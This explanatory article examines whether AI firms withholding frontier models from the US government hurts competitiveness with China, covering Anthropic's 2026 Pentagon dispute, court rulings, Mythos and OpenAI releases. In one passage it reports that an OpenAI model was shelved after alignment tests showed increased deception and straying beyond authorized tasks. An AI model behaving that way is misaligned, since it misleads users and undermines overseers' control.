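# Whether Withholding Frontier AI from Government on Safety Grounds Harms Competitiveness with China

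## What it means to withhold a frontier model from a government

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. In the United States, private companies own these models, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), and the government is a customer. Sometimes a company withholds its strongest model from the government, or limits how the government may use it, and cites safety as the reason. Critics say that this gives China an advantage and that the state should get the best models first. Defenders of the companies answer that the models are not ready for some of the government's intended uses, that someone has to set limits on a government, or that the argument about a race with China relies on a gap nobody has measured well. The dispute intensified in 2026, after contract talks between Anthropic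 and the Pentagon collapsed. Both "withholding" and "competitiveness" have several meanings in this debate.

### Why companies own the models

As late as 2019, the largest AI supercomputers were government machines, such as Summit and Sierra at the US Department of Energy. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies then owned less than 40% of the computing power in a worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers. By 2025 they owned about 80%, and the share owned by governments and universities had fallen from about 60% to about 15%. The shift was driven by commercial investment, which grew once models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had found paying uses. Bigger machines produced better models, which attracted more users and more investment. Public budgets grew more slowly. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, while the hardware alone for xAI's Colossus, the largest known machine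 in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers, but governments disclose theirs more readily than companies do, so the real shift may be larger.

Model development moved to industry along with the computing hardware. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from a university. American developers made 50 and Chinese developers 30. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, but industry's lead over universities is large enough to leave little doubt.

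A state that wants such a model must therefore buy it, borrow it or compel someone to hand it over. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the resulting prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers. When a government buys a model, the supplier can refuse the sale or attach conditions to it.

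### What a developer may be doing when it withholds

Withholding is a developer's decision not to supply a model to a government, to supply it late, or to supply it only with limits. At least five different acts fit that description.

A developer may release a model to nobody, but the "unreleased" models in Stanford HAI's count include some that select partners can use. A government can be one of those partners, so keeping a model from the public can give the government an advantage over those without access. Anthropic kept the first version of Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, from the public. The National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless uses versions of Mythos on an experimental basis, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

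A developer may also release a model late or in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 so that people had time to study each version. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the restricted releases of 2026 as a consolidation of that practice. Governments may also wait because of security clearance and purchasing rules, which is not withholding, though it feels the same to a government analyst. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were released to the public in July 2026 and reached federal customers only afterwards, through a service cleared under FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud software. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed much of this kind of delay on "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their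 purchasing so that national security staff would no longer get models later than the public.

Under a use restriction, the government has the model, but a contract term or policy forbids certain uses of it. Anthropic wanted two such terms, one against mass surveillance of US citizens and one against fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", with the law as the only limit. A clause like Anthropic's doesn't affect a logistics planner or a translator, because it hinders only the uses it forbids and any similar use where an officer cannot tell whether it applies.

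A developer can also withhold capabilities through a model's refusals. Contract terms bind people, while refusals come from the model's training or from filters around it, so a developer can loosen one without loosening the other. In February 2026, OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its usual safeguards, according to Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. The model could therefore still decline lawful requests from the military. Google and xAI accepted the clause and also removed some of their models' restrictions. Anthropic held out for limits in the contract, but it had already built special models for security customers that "refuse less" when they handle classified material, according to its announcement, *Claude Gov models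 for U.S. national security customers*.

The Pentagon cares about refusals as well as contract terms. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI acknowledges that the department proposed this wording, but says that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the executed version, then retracted the confirmation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department) describes a deal that permits use for all lawful purposes but provides the models only through the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates, with no "guardrails off" models. On the definition above, OpenAI also withholds something, mainly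 through engineering, under a contract that the Pentagon signed.

The last way to withhold a model is not to disclose that it exists. Every model goes through a period after training and before any announcement or release when only the developer's own staff use it. Officials cannot request a model they do not know exists. How much this matters depends on how long the period lasts and how much more capable undisclosed models are than public ones.

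Some losses of access look like withholding but result from the government's own actions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. Anthropic responded by suspending the models for all customers, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One. In a separate case, after Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon decided to do without the company's products and designated it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers defense systems, which bars its products from covered military contracts.

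### What a government may be asking for

In the summer of 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean several arrangements, which differ considerably in what they give the state and how much they burden the developer.

The most modest form of government access is testing before release. In the United States, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with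 the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see capabilities the safeguards might hide. Officials learn about a model through this testing, but soldiers and analysts don't get to use it in their work. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios, for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), that both were "ongoing" more than two months after the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

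When a government instead uses a model through a company's service, staff send their requests to a system that the company runs. The company can update the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or cut the customer off. OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon works this way. OpenAI says that running its own classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests) lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

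A government may instead want a copy of the model on its classified networks. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude reached American defense and intelligence users this way, inside software from the contractor Palantir. The company presumably has less daily control over such a copy. The White House memorandum shows why this appeals to the government. In it, Trump directed agencies to ensure, by contract "or other means", that no vendor can disable, degrade or secretly modify a system they depend on.

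To be fully independent of the developer, a government would need the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer, retrain it and remove its refusals. The weights of open-weight models are free to download. For the closed American models, handing over the weights would be a far larger concession than any of the others, and a far larger loss if the copy were stolen. Neither the memorandum nor the June executive order on frontier models mentions weights.

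Government agencies also differ in what they want from frontier models. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and handles much of the government's cyber work, uses Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to judge how well it finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to the New York Times reporting in Defense One. Under the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director also decides which models pass a classified threshold of hacking ability. Developers may volunteer those models to the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Pentagon wants models for planning, intelligence and combat, while civilian agencies mostly want them for ordinary office work and for help defending their computers. The European Union's AI Office, as a regulator,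 can demand access to a general-purpose model under published law, which RUSI contrasts with the classified American threshold.

A company can agree to work with one government office while refusing another. In mid-2026, Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI, a working relationship with the NSA and a lawsuit against the Pentagon, so the claim that it withheld its models from the government was only partly true.

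### What competitiveness consists of

*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), testimony to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on December 2, 2025, usefully divides the contest into three dimensions: the race to build the most capable models, the spread of each country's AI around the world, and adoption "across the economy and particularly for national security". Tarun Chhabra spoke as Anthropic's head of national security. Anthropic sells to the government, and the controls on chips and model access that he recommended would hold back its Chinese competitors, although by its own account it had already given up revenue by cutting off Chinese-owned customers. The three-part division does not depend on his recommendations. Splitting the third dimension in two gives four parts, because an army and an economy can adopt AI at very different speeds.

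Of the parts of competitiveness, withholding affects the lead in model capability least directly, because a model does not get worse when the Pentagon lacks it. Chhabra named energy, talent and above all computing power as the resources that decide this race, and did not list government access. A dispute with the government could still slow a developer through lost revenue or official punishment, or help a rival that takes over the contract.

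The critics' case is most natural for military and intelligence use, and Chhabra agreed with them there. He called it "critical" that the government use the best capabilities of all American frontier labs in defense and intelligence, and he warned that America could "sprint ahead" in building models and still lose through slow adoption. The size of the harm depends on the substitute model, meaning the best one the government can still use, and on whether the government can make use of what it has. One US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official said this was because GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. This is one anonymous estimate, but it describes a bottleneck in the government's own network that a new supplier would not remove.

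How widely a model spreads through the economy depends on who besides the government can get it. A developer that refuses to sell to the Pentagon may still sell to every bank and hospital in the country, in which case the refusal doesn't slow adoption in the economy. A developer that releases a model to nobody, or only to a few dozen partners, holds back the whole economy as well as the government.

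The opposite policy, giving the US government first access, can reduce adoption of American models abroad. RUSI argues that privileged American access and the sudden cut-off of June 2026 push other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national program already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI's argument is a forecast about incentives, not a measured effect. If it is right, giving the US government first access has a drawback in the same contest that the policy is meant to win.

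The harm from withholding a model depends on the alternative it is compared with. If the alternative is the same model with no conditions, a clause forbidding autonomous weapons deprives the military of whatever those weapons would have added. If it is a rival's model under a contract without the clause, the loss is the difference between the two products, which may be large, small or negative. And if the Pentagon could have kept the model by accepting the clause, some of the loss comes from its own decision. Each assessment should therefore specify which act, by which company or agency, harms which part of American competitiveness with China, and compared with what alternative that was actually available.

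## Who withheld which model from whom in 2026

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's ban

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons applied from the start. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was otherwise looser than for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. These facts were undisputed in court, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. The two limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic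 a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions to Under Secretary Emil Michael, saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

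Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. He said that if Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. He said he might instead take Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. The two threats were in tension, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep and the second that the government needed it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

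On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026).

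Civilian agencies followed Trump's order over the next week. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the day the order was issued. The Treasury ended all use of Claude, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Neither the Treasury nor the Commission had an evident stake in either of the disputed uses.

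Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, after the announcements, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had written the memorandum that justified the designation. In it he complained that Anthropic's terms restricted the department more than the law did, that the company wanted a role in approving operations, that it was negotiating through the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war.

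The ban turned out narrower than Hegseth's post had suggested. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that Justice Department lawyers conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department of War. Contractors could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the Department of War separately told them not to. Microsoft had already concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers and expected "minimal impacts".

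### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10, a 2010 provision, allows the defense secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) emphasized that the two designations were separate and rested on separate legal authority. On March 9 it challenged the section 4713 designation directly in that court. The same day it challenged the section 3252 designation before Lin in California, together with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Because the challenges were in separate courts, each side could win one.

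Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 against all three measures before her. It took effect a week later, but did not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. On April 8 three judges of the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it, which left the Pentagon with one designation in force and one on hold. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military purchasing during a war. (The war with Iran had begun just after Hegseth's deadline.) The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) includes the passage in which the judges named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus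 for the designation.

On August 27, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet Congress's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. By the time of this final ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a back door into deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic, which officials tied to the company's conduct in the press. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing beforehand, and acted arbitrarily. She held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the Hegseth directive and the section 3252 designation set aside. She also refused the government a seven-day stay because it had complied with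 the earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it.

Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps. She also repeated that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes.

On September 25, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to a Reuters story in Federal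 Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

His worry is hard to reconcile with the California case, where Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. However, a model can still refuse a task without any action by the company. The Pentagon can test for refusals before it deploys a model, and it does test each new version of Claude.

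Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 act as aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She thought the act's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

Anthropic petitioned for rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority's rule gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which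 the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive, though three cases are thin support for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon may lawfully keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling against the wider boycott and the ban across civilian agencies remains in effect.

### A phase-out without a clear end

Trump's six-month period ended on August 27, which happened to be the day of Lin's ruling. A March 5 memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days, or until September 1, but neither date proved final.

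In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, warning that they would risk their business with the Pentagon unless all their software for weapons and control systems was free of Anthropic's products by September 1. Sanger, Volz and colleagues reported in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) that within a month the contractors learned they could disregard the instruction for now. Meanwhile, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had kept using Anthropic's models.

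In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. His figure measures workload, so it doesn't count contractors' software, and it's unclear whether the remaining 10% includes the NSA's use of Mythos. The Pentagon could therefore finish moving its classified work while contractors' software still contained Claude and the NSA, one of its own agencies, still used Mythos.

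### Who took Claude away from the Pentagon?

On one account, the government removed a product it could have kept. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead invoked a rarely used law and sought an immediate halt. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits that the Pentagon had accepted since 2024, and Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another vendor if it preferred one. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from.

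On the rival account, Anthropic's terms left the Pentagon no acceptable choice. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, blamed the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Joel Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In his view, the restrictions reduce a model's value by much more than the loss of the two prohibited uses, because a commander has to know in advance whether a plan falls under a prohibition and what happens if it does.

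Michael gave the most concrete evidence for this. He declared that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a usage limit. If that is accurate, a commander might have needed a company's permission in an emergency. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage limits. Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to the operation one of his executives had questioned.

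Thayer's argument explains why the Pentagon might decline to sign a new contract. It is a much weaker explanation of why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's own lawyers weakened the argument further by telling Lin that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to suit its own moral and policy judgments. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by accepting the terms on February 27. If so, the Pentagon's lack of choice did not result from the terms.

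The first account is also incomplete, because under Hegseth's January rule the Pentagon would probably have stopped buying Claude even if nobody had mentioned supply-chain risk. It is easier to assign responsibility for each part of the loss separately. Anthropic withheld two uses of Claude. Because the Pentagon insisted on a uniform contract clause, the military then lost Claude entirely. The orders of February 27 extended the loss to civilian agencies and tried to extend it to the contractors' other business.

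The designation could also have hurt one of the American companies expected to keep the country ahead of China. Anthropic told Lin that the full measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". These are the company's own projections, but the government did not rebut them.

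### Mythos Preview

On April 7, less than six weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic announced that it would release Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, for defensive cybersecurity work under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic said attackers could use the model's hacking skill as readily as defenders could. Parts of Trump's government badly wanted the model.

The government got early access to Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it supplied the model to anyone outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei discussed collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy the model, and the Office of Management and Budget was drawing up protocols for other agencies. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's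 services only weeks before.

Two agencies are known by name, but the full list is not public. Even so, the Mythos decision is a poor example of a company withholding a model from the government, because the NSA had it while most American businesses did not. The restriction had no fixed end date. By June the company had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### The June export-control order

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to both new models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (2026). Constantin, however, describes the order as an instruction to suspend them. If the order covered only foreigners, it was Anthropic that cut off American customers in order to comply.

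Anthropic may have had little alternative. Sanger and colleagues found that the ban on foreigners shut out even some of the people who had built Mythos. A company that serves businesses through shared accounts also cannot easily tell which users are foreign nationals. Developers in India lost access to the models overnight. American customers did too, although DiMolfetta described the order as not targeting them.

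The models became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The interruption lasted 19 days.

By June 23, eleven days after the order, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, connected the loss to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, not to the export controls. The cause is uncertain, since either Anthropic's general suspension or a Pentagon official enforcing the ban on the company could have cut off the agency. In both cases, a government measure led to the loss. The NSA had Mythos again by August, and some of its staff may never have lost it.

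### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which cited security. An anonymous source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted confirmation that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

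It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and that he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July. White House officials had previewed its abilities before that release, weeks before ordinary federal staff could use it.

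OpenAI decided on its own to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. News of the decision came on September 28. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

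It remains unclear whether any agency had GPT-6.1 Astra. CAISI's testers may have seen it, but that would not have given analysts and soldiers access. The reported defects also affect how much they would have gained from it, because a model that strays outside its authorized task is a liability on a classified network too.

### The decisions by decision-maker

Anthropic's refusal in February is the only known case in 2026 in which a company decided on its own to deny an American agency's request. The table splits the Pentagon dispute and the June episode into separate decisions because different people made them.

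| Who decided | Decision | Who lost what | Stated ground | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses", February 26 | The Pentagon: two uses of Claude | Claude's unreliability in autonomous weapons; gaps in surveillance law | Both limits dated from 2024 |
| Anthropic | Kept Mythos Preview from general release, April 7 | The public; the NSA and NASA reportedly had the model | Hacking ability | No fixed end; newer models by June |
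| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | All prospective users; any agency's access is unclear | Poor results in alignment tests | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| OpenAI, at the White House's request | Limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners, June | Everyone else, including most federal staff | Security | Until July |
| Anthropic, in response to the Commerce Department | Suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | All customers | Compliance with the export-control order | Until July 1 |
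| Commerce Department | Restricted foreign access to the same two models, June 12 | Foreign nationals, including some Anthropic staff | Export control | Until July 1 |
| Trump | Ordered all agencies off Anthropic's products, February 27 | Civilian agencies at once; the Pentagon after six months | The company's attempt to "strong-arm" the military | Under injunction since spring |
| Hegseth | Designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, March 3 | The Pentagon and contractors on covered work: Claude | Risk to military systems; distrust of the company | One designation in force, one set aside; rehearing request pending on November 20 |

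## The case for giving governments the most capable models first

People who want agencies to have the best models first usually argue from the race with China. They seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but its parts recur in speeches, memoranda and op-eds. Put together, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier models already give a real advantage in war, intelligence and hacking. (Factual)
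2. China's best models are close behind America's. (Factual)
3. The Chinese state can draw on China's own labs. (Factual)
4. A delay before American agencies can use a model therefore narrows or reverses the American advantage. (Factual: a prediction that rests on the first three)
5. Keeping that advantage matters more than whatever the country gives up by putting its agencies ahead of other users. (Value judgment)
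6. So agencies should have the best models before anyone else. (Conclusion)

The conclusion doesn't follow without the fifth premise, which speakers tend to leave out. Someone could accept that delay weakens America against China and still think that hospitals and power companies should get a new model on the same day as the NSA. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum comes closest to stating the premise officially when it says that the country's defenders "deserve the most advanced AI in the world". But this doesn't fully state the premise, since soldiers can have the most advanced AI without making anyone else wait for it.

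### How well the factual premises hold up

The best evidence of an advantage is in cybersecurity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that its team fixed more security bugs in April 2026 with Mythos than in the previous 15 months combined, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. But Firefox is one product maintained by people who know its code, while the Pentagon has to defend what its technology chief, Emil Michael, described as a patchwork of often antiquated and buggy systems. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, forecasts that models like Mythos will cut the time for finding and fixing bad code from days or weeks to "minutes to seconds", according to Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense* (2026).

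Outside cybersecurity, the evidence mostly shows that the government uses AI, not that it gains an advantage from it. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December, according to The Decoder. That is about half of the Pentagon's three million staff, but they use it for everything from office chores to combat planning, so the number is weak evidence of military advantage. Until the ban, the Pentagon also used Anthropic's tools in Maven, a system that analyzes intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes in Iran. Commanders evidently found the tools useful, though how much they added isn't known. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects that in the near future AI will help analysts evaluate scattered information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks (Defense One, 2026).

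On the second premise, Sanger and colleagues found that officials commonly believe America leads by about six months. On the third, a writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, argued that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, gave an example from the current war, alleging that Chinese companies had given Iran satellite intelligence that helped it hit American bases. However, Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’* also reports that US officials were divided over how much of a threat such information posed, and that China's foreign ministry called the imagery open-source and the trade routine. The example also concerns imagery firms, not the labs that train frontier models.

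Whether delay wipes out the American lead depends partly on how long the delay lasts. Suppose American labs are six months ahead. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its Top Secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). An agency that waited that long for every model would be a year behind a Chinese agency with immediate access to Chinese labs' models. By contrast, a Pentagon official told Sanger and colleagues that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. At that speed, an American agency would keep almost all of the six-month lead. Chinese agencies also face delays, and each month of those offsets a month of American delay.

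The government waited for GPT-4 because the model needed a secure cloud cut off from the internet, so a more compliant developer would not have shortened the wait much. If premise 4 is true, it counts against delay from any cause, including the government's own decisions. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, used it this way when he warned that a long conflict with Anthropic could become "a massive liability for United States national security", as MeriTalk reported. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assessed the June memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations. In it, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asked how the country benefits from losing the technology of a leading AI company.

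Going without a particular model does not always harm an agency immediately. In April, while the White House was still negotiating for Mythos, Brigadier General Reid Novotny said that operators at Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defense command, were "very well set for what they need right now". As the command's chief AI officer, Novotny had reason to sound prepared, but he also told Axios, in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), that the command was building systems in which it could swap one model for another, even an open-source Chinese one. A writer in The Cipher Brief thinks a three-month lead in models can vanish if the other side is better at using AI to speed up operations. If so, an agency gains more from learning to use models quickly than from being first to receive each one.

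### "Without delay" and "first"

Most of the official documents stop short of calling for governments to get the most capable models first. In the White House memorandum of June 5 (NSPM-11), Trump told the security agencies to make frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The aim was "technological overmatch", military jargon for a decisive technical edge. The memorandum defines delay relative to when the public gets a model, so an agency that received each model on its public release date would meet the requirement.

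Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set a looser target in the Department of War's AI strategy in January (2026). He wanted the latest models deployed within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. An agency could meet that target even if it got every model a month after the public did.

Defense One reported that Kosiba wants "all the models". Access to every company's products would satisfy that, whether it came early or late. He spoke more urgently about China, saying "We can't fall behind, not even for a moment." But the advantage he described goes to whoever integrates AI into their work and makes full use of their data, which takes much longer than obtaining a model.

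Only the June executive order gives the government access before other users. That early access lasts at most 30 days and covers only models with strong hacking skills whose developers volunteer them. For ordinary planning and analysis, the official position is that agencies should get models no later than the public.

The documents also differ on how much risk to accept for speed. Hegseth told the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". That comparison depends on an estimate of how likely each harm is and a judgment about how much each would matter, and he gave figures for neither. Trump's memorandum demands speed but also requires agencies to test models and make sure they are reliable and controllable. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads it as treating speed and safeguards as "joint requirements". Small Wars Journal's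 *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead presents it as a shift from governance first to adoption first, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the testing duties as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. If agencies take those duties seriously, "without delay" has to mean without unnecessary delay, and they should hold back any model that fails its tests.

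Some supporters outside government want fewer conditions. In an April 2026 op-ed in Fortune, a retired general argued that wartime innovation now moves in cycles of weeks, so companies' approval processes and shifting policies slow the United States and "create openings" for rivals. If the cycles are that short, a delay of a month or two matters much more than it did for earlier weapons.

### Patching networks and breaking into them

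The case for early access has a defensive version and an offensive one, and they support different policies.

The defensive version of the argument is that a new model can find unnoticed flaws in software, and attackers will soon have a model that can do the same. Defenders who get the model earlier have a head start on finding and fixing those flaws, which helps only to the extent that they can patch them before attackers catch up. The argument applies whether the attacker is China or a criminal gang with the same tool.

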